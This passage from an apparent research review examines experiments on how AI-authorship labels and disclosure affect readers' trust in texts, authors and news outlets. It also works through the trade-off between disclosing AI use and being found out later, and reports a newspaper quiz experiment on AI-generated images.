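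The wider literature is less consistent than these two studies. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of news audiences. Only ten provided evidence about disclosure, and most of those found no effect or an effect that depended on circumstances such as topic or wording. Licenji and Hoxha judged the studies too different to pool.

Counting null results can make a small effect look like no effect. The median study in the review had about 336 participants. With two equal groups, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Several label effects found in large studies are smaller than that, so the review is better evidence against a large penalty than against a small one.

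### What readers think "AI-generated" means

Readers may be reacting to more than the publisher meant to disclose. In March 2024 Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain to find out why labels lower credibility. Some participants saw the label without an explanation. Others first read a definition of "AI-generated", which described one of three levels of involvement:

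- A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style.
- A journalist chose the topic and supplied the sources, and AI wrote a first draft.
- AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

Compared with no label, the label significantly lowered ratings when participants had no definition of it or had the third one. It made no significant difference with the first or second definition. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers who see only "AI-generated" assume full automation. When asked directly what the label meant, participants also agreed most with the meaning that AI had written the whole article.

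The first definition of "AI-generated" would cover text that a person mainly wrote, which this report calls AI-assisted. A bare label on such a text would mislead readers about how it was written and hurt the author. The *Financial Times* note on Hausmann's column was more informative because it explained that AI had condensed a longer draft. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that readers would hold this explanation against the text less than a plain "AI-generated" label, though their experiments tested headlines and involved no breach of a newspaper's rules.

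A small Dutch study suggests that more detailed disclosure is not always better. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. In the first of three sessions, the articles carried no notice. In the other two, one group saw a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a paragraph that listed the AI's tasks, confirmed that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

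The one-line notice did not lower trust. Articles with it scored an average of 10.4 out of 15, compared with 10.3 for articles without a notice. The detailed, paragraph-long notice brought the average down to 9.9, but trust fell only for lifestyle articles, from 9.9 to 9.2. Participants would have subscribed to the fictional news outlet after 50% of the sessions without a notice, 44% of those with the one-line notice and 28% of those with the detailed notice. Even so, about two thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed notice.

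The two results may differ because readers respond to how much of the work they think the machine did. Altay and Gilardi's definitions reassured readers who had assumed the machine did everything. The one-line notices in Prajod and colleagues' study already implied that it hadn't, so the longer version mostly listed more things the machine had done. If this explanation is right, a longer notice helps only when it corrects an overestimate of the machine's share.

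Prajod and colleagues also measured something close to useful wariness by letting participants spend a token to see the source behind an article. Participants did so for 31% of articles without a notice, 42% with a one-line notice and 46% with the detailed notice. If a one-line notice really makes readers check more without trusting less, it achieves much of what defenders of unlabelled text hope for, and does so for every reader who sees it.

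The evidence for this finding is limited. The session without a notice always came first, so participants may have checked more in later sessions simply because they had got used to the tokens. In interviews, they mentioned interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking. The analysis covers only 34 people because it excludes six who didn't notice or read the notice in at least one session, despite being told to read it. Ordinary newspaper readers, who get no such instruction, would presumably miss notices more often.

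Specialists respond differently again. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested 69 readers with training in machine learning, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. They rated summaries of research papers that the papers' authors had written, that a model had edited, or that a model had generated from the full paper. One group knew which was which. The other had to guess, and got 35 of 98 right, where chance would give about 33. The table gives their estimated average trust on a scale from −2 to 2:

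| Summary | Authorship hidden | Authorship disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by a person, edited by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Generated by a model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues emphasise that trust was higher with disclosure, even for fully generated summaries, but the rise for those was a negligible 0.03, compared with 0.40 and 0.55 for the other two kinds. Fully generated summaries also went from being the most trusted of the three kinds without disclosure to the least trusted with it.

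These readers gave extra credit to work they knew a person had taken part in, and a model's editing didn't reduce that credit. They didn't mark the machine's work down in absolute terms. The two groups contained different people, with only about 35 in each, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that whether a study finds a penalty for labelled machine text depends on what it compares that text with. A study would have found no penalty here compared with unlabelled text, but a clear one compared with text labelled "human-written".

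### Labels on true and false claims

A loss of credibility helps readers only if false claims lose more than true ones. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so readers became more sceptical but told true from false about as well as before. This is roughly what one would expect, since readers learned from the label who had worded a headline, not whether it was true.

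For *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) showed 433 people in China eight posts between March and May 2024. GPT-4 wrote all the posts, which covered food safety and disease prevention in the style of the social media platform Weibo. Four were correct, and four repeated rumours that a Chinese fact-checking site had debunked.

For each participant, the survey software randomly assigned each post to appear with or without a red notice at the top reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants knew that some posts would be wrong, and rated the credibility of each from 1 to 5.

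The notice lowered belief in the correct posts by 0.21 points and raised belief in the false ones by 0.71. The second figure follows from adding up the coefficients in Lin and Zhang's statistical model, which gives these averages relative to the correct posts with a notice:

| | Correct posts | False posts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | +0.21 | −0.63 | 0.84 |
| AI notice | 0 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

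Without the notice, participants believed the correct posts 0.84 points more than the false ones. With it, they could no longer tell the two apart, and believed the false posts very slightly more, a difference that could be due to chance.

A general rise in scepticism at least makes readers more accurate when most claims are false. But if belief in true claims falls while belief in false ones rises, readers become less accurate whatever the proportion of true to false claims. If Lin and Zhang's result had been typical, it would be a strong argument against labels, at least ones worded like theirs.

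Lin and Zhang suggest that the notice led participants to think of machines as objective, which made false posts that sounded factual more believable. They add that people see AI as cold and lacking in human expertise, which could have made the explanations in the correct posts less convincing. They link the perceived objectivity to China's relatively favourable attitudes to AI. Participants with more negative attitudes did show a smaller rise in belief in the false food posts, as this account would predict. But Lin and Zhang had expected the opposite results for both kinds of post, and they devised this explanation afterwards without testing it.

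The effect also seems to have been stronger for food than for disease. For participants with average attitudes to AI, the notice raised belief in the false posts about food by 1.05 points. The overall rise was 0.71, so the rise for the false posts about disease must have been nearer 0.4. Each subject had only two false posts, so roughly three quarters of the overall effect came from two short texts about food. Lin and Zhang found no sign that individual posts were driving the result, but they concede that eight posts are too few for a statistically powerful check.

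The choice of posts may also have helped to produce the crossover. Lin and Zhang used a pretest to select correct posts that people found credible and false posts that people found unconvincing. Ratings of both therefore had more room to move towards the middle of the scale than away from it, and anything that made participants less sure of their judgement would have pushed them that way. This doesn't obviously explain why ratings of the false posts moved more than three times as far as those of the correct ones.

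Other researchers haven't found that labels damage discernment. Altay and Gilardi's labels affected true and false headlines alike. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, describes an experiment by Li and Yang with accurate and inaccurate text, in which labels had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share. Lin and Zhang's result shows that a label can damage discernment under some conditions, but establishing how common those conditions are would require testing more posts, on more subjects and in other countries.

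None of these experiments found that an AI label improved discernment. This gives little support for leaving text unlabelled, because labelled readers already had the information that unlabelled readers are expected to work out. If knowing that a machine wrote a text doesn't help people judge its claims, suspecting it is unlikely to help more.

### The implied truth effect

Labels may also change how readers see unlabelled text. The idea comes from research on fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached warnings to some false headlines and found that people then rated headlines without warnings as more accurate. A missing warning can mean that somebody checked the headline and found nothing wrong, or that nobody has checked it yet, and readers seem to give some weight to the first possibility.

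In the first experiment of *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026), scores for unmarked headlines rose by about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, while warnings lowered the scores of the headlines that carried them by about 0.032. This effect on unmarked headlines is small, about a third the size of the loss, but it could matter a good deal if unmarked falsehoods greatly outnumber marked ones. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that explaining the labelling policy to participants doesn't remove the effect.

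AI labels could have the same effect. If a newspaper labelled some machine-written columns and missed others, readers might take the missed ones for human work and trust them more than before. Readers would be right to trust unlabelled columns a little more, as in the example with 100 columns, but they could easily overestimate how many machine-written columns the newspaper had caught.

Altay and Gilardi looked for this effect in both of their experiments and didn't find it. In the first experiment, one group saw labels on only half of the machine-written headlines, which is close to what would happen in practice. The labels had no significant effect on the unlabelled headlines, whether a person or a machine had written them. In the second experiment, unlabelled headlines gained 0.04 points on the six-point scale, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.11.

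That interval is too wide to be conclusive. It easily includes Pennycook and colleagues' gain of 0.011, which would be about 0.06 on Altay and Gilardi's scale. Another weakness of the second experiment is that Altay and Gilardi told all participants beforehand that any AI-generated headlines would be labelled. The comparison group then saw no labels, so they already had reason to think that every headline was human-written. Labelling some headlines for other participants could therefore do little to make the unlabelled ones more credible than they were to the comparison group.

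The first experiment didn't have that problem, but it may not have been sensitive enough. Its "False" labels, for which the implied truth effect is established, had no significant effect on the unlabelled true headlines either, so it provides little evidence about whether AI labels cause the effect. The implied truth effect remains a plausible risk of AI labels on text, but the experiments here don't demonstrate it.

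The evidence for images is better. In April 2025 Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with images that AI had generated or altered, and asked whether the events in the pictures had really happened. Two groups saw labels on three of the six. Labels lowered an image's perceived authenticity by about 0.27 standard deviations, while unlabelled images gained 0.057, about a fifth as much. The gain was clearer for authentic photographs than for unlabelled AI images, where it was not statistically significant. If that difference is real, the gain went mostly to authentic photographs, but Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to be sure.

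*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes another image experiment, which points to a more harmful spillover. Labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated images, as intended. But participants also became more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and to doubt true claims that came with labelled images. They had begun to judge whether claims were true by the label, which only showed how an image was made.

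Labels are likely to have weaker effects on text than on images. A news photograph is evidence that something happened, but not if AI generated it. An "AI-generated" label on a picture, or the absence of one, therefore bears directly on whether to believe it. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on images lowered belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. But a column about tariffs is an argument, and it may be just as sound if a machine worded it.

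Wang and colleagues' label reduced perceived accuracy by about 4% of the scale. If unlabelled text gained between a fifth and a third of that, its perceived accuracy would rise by about 1% of the scale. This is a rough estimate, but detecting a change that small would take a very large experiment. The change would hardly affect readers of any single column, though it could add up across the many columns that carry no label.

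To counter the implied truth effect, Pennycook and colleagues also tested adding a "Verified" label to headlines that had passed a check. This removed the effect, because it was then clear that nobody had checked the unlabelled headlines. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that a "Human-made" label might solve the same problem for AI labels. To use it on guest columns, the newspaper would first have to find out which ones a person had written.

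## Experiments on authors who disclose or are found out

Most of the label experiments asked readers about a text. An author deciding whether to admit using a model also has a reputation to protect, because readers can think less of the author without thinking less of the text. Several researchers have measured how much people trust a person or institution that discloses AI use. A few have also measured what happens when someone else reveals the AI use, as readers did with Hausmann and Druckenmiller.

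### People who admit using AI

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, report 13 experiments in which people judged somebody who either disclosed using AI for a task or didn't. They judged supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds, among others. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that more than 5,000 people took part and that disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

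In the grading experiment, students had less trust in a professor who had used AI than in one who had used a teaching assistant, as Glessmer (2025) notes in a blog post that quotes the paper at length. This suggests that a dislike of delegation does not explain the whole penalty. Doubts about the software do not fully explain it either, because people trusted a person who used AI even less than an AI doing the same task alone. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to confusion about the person's role.

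Trust fell even when the person softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output. This seems to conflict with Altay and Gilardi's finding that readers didn't mark down headlines when they knew AI had only improved the style. But those readers were judging headlines rather than people. Polishing a headline needn't make it less accurate, whereas admitting to even a small shortcut may make someone look less dependable.

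It also made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Any credit people earned for volunteering the information was too small to cancel the penalty. People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate still penalised its users, but less severely. People who often used AI themselves were no more forgiving than those who didn't.

### Why admitting it costs trust

Schilke and Reimann explain their findings in terms of legitimacy, the sense that someone is acting properly for their role. People still expect professors and writers to do their own grading and writing, and disclosing AI use draws attention to the fact that they haven't.

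*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, asked 94 participants to imagine working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half of them saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their trust in him averaged 2.38, about 15% lower than the other half's average of 2.81. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.82 points.

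Participants who saw the disclosure also judged the director's methods to be less typical and the director himself to be less committed and authentic. Schilke and Reimann propose that people first notice something unusual, then consider whether the person made an effort and meant what he wrote, and trust him less if they doubt either. The results fit this sequence but can't establish it, because the researchers measured the three judgements without manipulating them.

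If the account is right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary and stops catching people's attention. The penalty may already vary from person to person. Before the experiment, Schilke and Reimann asked 130 other people about an acquaintance who disclosed screening job applicants with ChatGPT, and 54 of them had no concerns. So even when there is a penalty on average, many readers may not mind, as Claudia Sahm apparently didn't in Druckenmiller's case.

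### Readers who learn how much a machine wrote

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, a study by Hiroki Nakano and colleagues, varied the amount of AI use it reported to readers. Its 261 Japanese participants each read four texts from a set of 18 that included thank-you letters, news reports and a campaign speech. They rated each text's fictitious author, then were told that AI had generated or edited a certain share of the text, from 0 to 100%. The software highlighted the supposed AI sentences, and participants rated the author again. GPT-4o had written every text, so the researchers could report any share they chose.

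The larger the AI's share, the lower readers rated the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. In 183 written comments, readers called the AI use appropriate or reported no change of opinion, and about two thirds of those comments concerned shares below 50%. In another 103, readers complained that the author had made too little effort, and three quarters of those concerned shares of 50% or more. Readers may therefore care about the amount of AI use when they can see it on the page, even if a vague assurance about "proofreading" doesn't help.

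Trustworthiness ratings fell most for people who wrote personal messages, by 2 points more on a scale 36 points wide than for people who wrote descriptive texts such as encyclopedia entries. Ratings fell about as much for persuasive texts as for descriptive ones. This isn't a clean test of whether columnists would escape the harshest reaction, because the persuasive group included an apology letter as well as a campaign speech and a comment on a news article. Nakano and colleagues write that AI use "boosted perceived competence" for persuasive texts, but their statistical model indicates only that perceived competence fell less for these texts than for descriptive ones.

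In 132 comments, participants blamed a mechanical or unnatural style. They had read and rated the same text minutes earlier, before they were told anything about AI. Some may have disliked the style from the start, but others probably noticed signs of AI only once they knew to look for them. If readers say a column's machine wording was obvious only after it has been exposed, their comments are weak evidence that they noticed it unaided.

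Participants who considered themselves skilled with AI, or good at recognising it, were more tolerant. The design may exaggerate the average reaction, because people who are asked the same questions again after learning one new fact can infer that their answers are supposed to change.

### Well-known authors

Schilke and Reimann's participants mostly judged strangers, whereas newspaper readers often know a guest columnist's name. Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent tested whether a reputation protects creators who disclose using AI. Carnevale (2026) describes the results in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI*. Participants heard a short piece of music for a video game. Some believed the Oscar-winning film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others believed a first-year music student had. Half of the participants also read that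 the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology".

Both composers lost reputation when participants learned that they had used AI. Zimmer's name still helped him in one way, because participants assumed he had relied on the AI less than the student had. Readers may similarly have credited Druckenmiller with most of his column's argument. He also had an advantage over Zimmer because his reputation rests on investing rather than writing, whereas Zimmer's rests on composing.

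In a second experiment reported in FIU's *AI may boost productivity* (2026), participants judged an advertising employee with a strong record of creative work. Disclosing AI use in that work harmed the employee's reputation, and disclosing it only for administrative tasks did slightly less harm. An employee who announced that they avoided AI on principle did no better than one who said nothing.

That last result is discouraging for "Human-made" labels, since readers who already assume a human author learn little from one. They may value the label more once they have AI in mind. Some of Nakano's participants, who did have AI in mind, thought better of an author after learning that the AI share was 0%.

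The penalty can also apply to the creator rather than the work. McGuire, in *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, found no reliable difference between ratings of work by human-AI pairs and work by pairs of humans. But people judged creators who worked with AI more negatively and thought they had put in less effort. An editor who checks only whether a disclosure makes a column less convincing could miss the damage to the columnist's reputation.

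### Short stories with a human or AI author

Fiction is a useful comparison because factual accuracy hardly matters there. The large studies vary the stated author from reader to reader, whereas Nakano and colleagues asked the same readers for ratings before and after revealing the authorship.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, is the biggest study, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants. Participants rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it. The average fall was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The researchers tried changing a story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. Statistically, readers' sense that the writing was less authentic accounted for the effect.

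In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg varied both the real and the stated author of a story. Their 1,498 participants rated ChatGPT's story as better and more absorbing than the human one, but rated either story higher if they believed a person had written it. In the published version, with 1,682 participants and six stories, the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026). The gain from using AI text is about as large as the average loss that Raj and colleagues found from disclosure. Altay and Gilardi found a similar balance with headlines. An author who discloses AI use may therefore be rated no worse than one who writes unaided, but lower than one who uses AI without disclosing it.

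Most of these studies compare an AI label with a human one, but authors who don't disclose AI use normally publish without either label. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) included a condition with no author line in an experiment with 254 readers of very short stories by Claude. On a seven-point scale, stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no author line. None of the differences was statistically reliable. The 4% gap between the human and AI labels is compatible with a penalty of 6%, which the experiment was too small to detect. There was also no sign that disclosure lowered ratings more than silence did, though a story without an author line is a poor proxy for a column with a byline.

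The label did change readers' guesses of how long the story took to write, from 148 minutes with a human label to 75 with no label and 6 with an AI label. Readers who thought it took more work enjoyed it more. But 43 of the 300 people recruited couldn't correctly recall who the author was supposed to be, although the label appeared directly above the story.

Lower ratings don't necessarily mean fewer readers. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked 654 people how much money and work they would give to finish a short story. *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Johnson, 2025) explains that participants said they preferred human writing but were willing to spend as much time and money on the AI-labelled story. Disclosure might therefore make readers admire an author somewhat less without reducing sales.

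### Disclosing first or being found out

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues compared disclosure with later exposure. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four Instagram posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, about antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, no AI had been involved in making the posts.

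One group of participants saw a notice on each post that AI had generated it, and a second saw a notice that AI had edited it. A third group saw a denial that the agency had used AI, and a fourth saw nothing about AI. A fifth group saw nothing about AI until after the last post, when they read that, according to news reports, the agency had used AI for messages like these and chosen not to disclose it.

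| Change on a seven-point scale | AI disclosed on the posts | AI revealed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the messages | −0.18 | Rated before the revelation |
| Trustworthiness of the CDC | −0.01 | −0.51 |

Disclosing the AI use at the start made the posts slightly less credible but left trust in the CDC almost unchanged. Trust fell much more when the AI use was revealed later. Most of that 0.51-point drop therefore probably reflects the concealment, or the embarrassment of press reports about it, rather than the AI use itself. Schilke and Reimann likewise found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it.

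The CDC kept its standing after early disclosure, while the people in Schilke and Reimann's experiments didn't. This may be partly because participants already had an opinion of the CDC, and a notice on a few posts gave them little reason to change it. Readers of the warehouse director's letter knew almost nothing else about him. Readers may also already have an opinion of a famous columnist, though Zimmer's losses suggest that fame isn't enough protection. Long and colleagues also distinguish early from late disclosure only for trustworthiness, not for perceived expertise, so the CDC's reputation may still have suffered somewhat.

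Early disclosure also reduced learning. Long and colleagues describe the loss as 17% less information, but their model gives 17% lower odds of a correct answer. Participants answered about 79% of the eight questions correctly on average, and lowering the odds by 17% from there gives about 76%, or roughly a quarter of a question fewer. The notice didn't change how often people clicked for more information. A notice that said "edited" was no better than one that said "generated", which fits Schilke and Reimann's results on gentler wording.

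According to Long and colleagues, participants didn't suspect AI when nobody mentioned it. The ratings support this indirectly. Explicitly denying AI use made the posts only 0.07 points more credible than saying nothing, a difference well within chance, and a denial should have helped more if many readers had been suspicious. Zhu and Molnar found the same lack of suspicion with messages that ChatGPT had actually written.

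The later claim that the posts were machine-made was false. Participants believed it enough for their trust in the agency to fall by half a point, so an honest institution could lose as much trust if a detector wrongly flagged its work.

### When silence pays

An author who has used a model can compare the two risks. Let D be the loss from disclosing, E the loss from exposure, and p the chance of exposure. A silent author loses E with probability p and otherwise nothing, so the expected loss is p × E. Silence pays when

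p × E < D, or equivalently p < D / E

If exposure is three times as costly as disclosure, silence pays as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three.

In Long and colleagues' results, disclosure mainly reduces belief in the message, while exposure reduces trust in the source. The results therefore give only a rough threshold, which depends on how the author weighs belief against trust. If an author would give up v points of trust in themselves for one extra point of belief in the message, then D is 0.18v + 0.01 and E is 0.51.

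| Value of belief in the message (v) | Silence pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | Always pays |

A health agency that needs the public to trust its next announcement should be near the top of the table. A guest columnist who wants to win one argument and doesn't expect to write again could be near the bottom. (The top row is especially uncertain. The margin of error on the 0.01 would allow a threshold of about 33%.)

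The figures in the table apply when exposure comes after readers have absorbed the message, as it did in the experiment. But Hausmann's readers voiced suspicions by the next day. If exposure comes early enough to reduce belief in the message as well, E rises to 0.51 + 0.18v, and the threshold for v = 1 drops from 37% to 28%. Quick exposure therefore deters authors more than slow exposure, even if both are equally likely.

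Many people seem to conclude that they are better off not disclosing their use of AI. Carnevale cites a 2025 workplace survey in which nearly half of employees concealed their use of AI tools, and writers on at least one real forum have also under-reported theirs. If the typicality account is right, this concealment also keeps the disclosure penalty high, because it makes AI use look rarer than it is.

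### What better detectors change

A detector exposes nobody until someone uses it. Suppose that p is the chance that someone checks a column multiplied by the chance that the detector catches it, and that everyone believes the result. With invented figures, the chance of exposure is:

| Chance that someone checks | Detector catches 50% | Detector catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 47.5% |
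| 90% | 45% | 85.5% |

For an author with a threshold of 37%, switching to the better detector changes the safer choice from silence to disclosure only in the middle row. With either detector, silence is the better choice in the top row and disclosure is the better choice in the bottom row. Free, simple tools can matter as much as accurate ones because they encourage more people to check.

Published columns can also be checked years later. If somebody has a 10% chance of exposing a column each year, the chance over five years is 41%, enough to pass the same threshold. Harrison Dupré's search through Alpert's earlier work shows how one accusation can lead to checks on many old articles. An author who expects to stop writing soon may not care about this later risk.

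Detector errors weaken the deterrent. If a detector exposes machine-written columns with probability p and falsely exposes human ones with probability f, writing without a model reduces an author's expected loss by only (p − f) × E, where E is the loss from being exposed. False accusations also make true ones easier to deny, which lowers E. Reducing false positives therefore strengthens the incentive to write without a model in two ways, even if the detector catches no more machine-written text.

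More exposure doesn't necessarily lead to more disclosure, because authors can also stop using the model. If the time it saves is worth less to them than D, they will never choose to use it and disclose. A better detector pushes these authors to write for themselves instead of using the model without saying so. Others may change how they use the model. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* proposes that creators who expect to disclose adjust how they work with AI because they fear that audiences won't recognise the creators' contribution. Its experiments used an image generator, so writers might respond differently.

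A publisher can add its own punishment to E, such as refusing future work. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure can make people comply with a compulsory disclosure rule if the organisation enforces it strictly, for instance with detectors. They warn in the 2026 follow-up that without enforcement, authors who obey the rule are penalised while those who conceal their AI use avoid the penalty.

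## Field experiments and surveys on general trust

An author caught using a model loses readers' trust, but the argument for unlabelled text concerns how readers then treat other people's writing. It predicts that readers who have caught one machine-written column will be warier of the next (spillover), and that they will mainly distrust writing that deserves it (discernment). In the largest experiment on spillover, a German newspaper showed its readers how easily AI could fool them.

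### A quiz for readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment conducted through a short quiz at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest newspaper apart from the tabloids. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and 1% of its website's visitors through a pop-up window, to take the quiz. One of the four researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works for the newspaper.

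Half of the readers saw three pairs of pictures and had to pick the AI-generated one in each pair. The other half saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to say which countries they came from. Both versions took about four minutes, so the groups differed mainly in whether they had been trying to spot AI. The experiment had 17,199 participants, 94% of them subscribers.

Readers got 28% of the answers right on the AI quiz, where guessing among the four options would have given 25%. More than a third got all three questions wrong, and about 2% got all three right. The other group got 88% of its answers right.

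Readers who had taken the AI quiz were 0.31 standard deviations more concerned about misinformation and trusted all six of the news sources they were asked about slightly less. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) gave the detailed figures in July 2026 slides with the same title. The last column here shows each change divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

| Source | Trust without the AI quiz (out of 3) | Change after the AI quiz | Change in standard deviations |
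|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.06 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.05 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −0.04 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −0.06 |

(The 2025 paper puts the overall fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations and the slides put it at 0.05. The difference seems to be one of method. The six separate changes average about 0.06, while an index that combines them fell by 0.09, because people's index scores vary less than their separate answers.)

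A quiz about a few pictures lowered trust in newspapers, broadcasters and social media, which is evidence of spillover but much weaker evidence of selectivity. The two most trusted sources lost about 0.02 points each and the other four lost about 0.04 on average, so the gap between the two groups widened by less than 0.02 on a three-point scale. Measured in standard deviations, the trusted sources lost about as much as the rest. Readers already rated TikTok and X close to zero, so those ratings had little room for a larger fall. Even so, the result looks more like general scepticism than better discernment.

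### Less trust but more visits

Campante and colleagues could match about 6,000 participants to the newspaper's records. In the three days after the quiz, the AI group's daily visits to the newspaper's pages rose by 0.114, or 2.5%, relative to the other group, from a base of about 4.7. The effect then shrank, and from the sixth day it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 4% of the comparison group had cancelled, against about 3% of the AI group. Campante and colleagues estimate that the subscriptions saved are worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

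They explain the combination of lower trust and higher demand with a simple model. Readers want accurate news, and every outlet reports the truth with some error. AI misinformation adds Δ to an ordinary outlet's error but only αΔ to a trustworthy outlet's, where α is between 0 and 1, because the trustworthy outlet can filter some of it out. Suppose the trustworthy outlet starts with an error of 2 and the ordinary one with 4. If Δ is 3 and α is one third, the errors become 3 and 7. Readers should now trust the better outlet less than before, but they have more reason to choose it over the ordinary one.

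Simon and Altay hoped for roughly this when they suggested that doubtful readers might turn to sources they consider authoritative. But the researchers tracked visits to only one newspaper, so they can't tell whether its readers spent less time on worse sources or just read more news. The extra visits also came from people who were already heavy readers. Light readers, who presumably had more to gain from switching to a reliable newspaper, didn't visit more often.

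The change in attitudes may not have lasted either. In February 2026 Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample and found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any of the six sources. The survey could hardly have detected an effect on trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, because respondents rated the newspaper 2.997 out of 3 on average. Concern about misinformation had more room to change, but the estimated effect was still close to zero.

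### From pictures to columns

The experiment used images rather than text, but some of the result should carry over. Most readers are bad at recognising machine prose too, and a quiz that proved this to them might well lower their trust in much the same way. (Nobody in the experiment had to notice anything unprompted, though, so it says nothing about the early steps of the chain.)

A bigger difference is that readers failed the quiz and so learned that they couldn't tell real pictures from fake ones. A reader who catches an obviously machine-written column could easily come to believe that they can tell machine writing from human writing.

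According to the slides, the AI version raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 6 among participants who found their quiz hard, but by only 0.08 among those who didn't. Visits also rose mainly among people who found the quiz hard, but that difference is small enough to be chance. The researchers' preregistration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025), included a comparison of readers by performance but did not predict its direction. The researchers caution that they did not assign difficulty at random, so people who found the quiz hard may have differed in other ways. If the pattern is real, it counts against the argument for unlabelled text, because the texts that readers catch are the ones that are easy to identify.

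The newspaper's role was also different, because it warned its readers about AI and they responded by visiting it more often. With an unlabelled column, the problem is in the newspaper itself. In the model, an outlet that stops filtering has an α of 1. The errors in the example then become 5 and 7, so the better outlet loses much of its relative advantage and demand for it falls. A newspaper that prints machine-written columns without checking them moves in that direction, at least if those columns are less reliable than the ones people write.

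The same team has since run a larger trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025). In September 2025 it divided about 150,000 subscribers into three groups. It emailed one group a link to an article and quiz on spotting fake videos, emailed another a link to an ordinary article, and sent the third no email. The registration lists no results yet. The trial measures visits and subscriptions rather than trust, and it also doesn't cover text.

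### Warnings that also lower belief in true news

Trust in a newspaper is only a rough guide to readers' discernment, which depends on their belief in individual claims. Most researchers who have measured that belief tested warnings about misinformation. Such warnings resemble the discovery that a column was AI-generated and unlabelled, because both give readers a reason for doubt.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard reference from before machine-written text was common. It tested fact-checks, media literacy tips (such as Facebook's list of ways to spot fake news) and news coverage of misinformation. All three reduced belief in false information but also made true information seem less credible.

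Exposure to falsehoods can have a similar effect on general trust. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024), in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, had 2,735 Americans rate the accuracy of headlines, and varied the share of false ones between 17% and 83%. The more falsehoods people saw, the less they trusted the news afterwards. The title of the 2023 preprint also mentioned more "skepticism in news judgment", but the published title replaces this with "overconfidence", so the drop in general trust is the firmer result. The overconfidence finding is evidence against the hope that bad text teaches good judgement, since seeing a lot of it apparently led people to overrate their own judgement.

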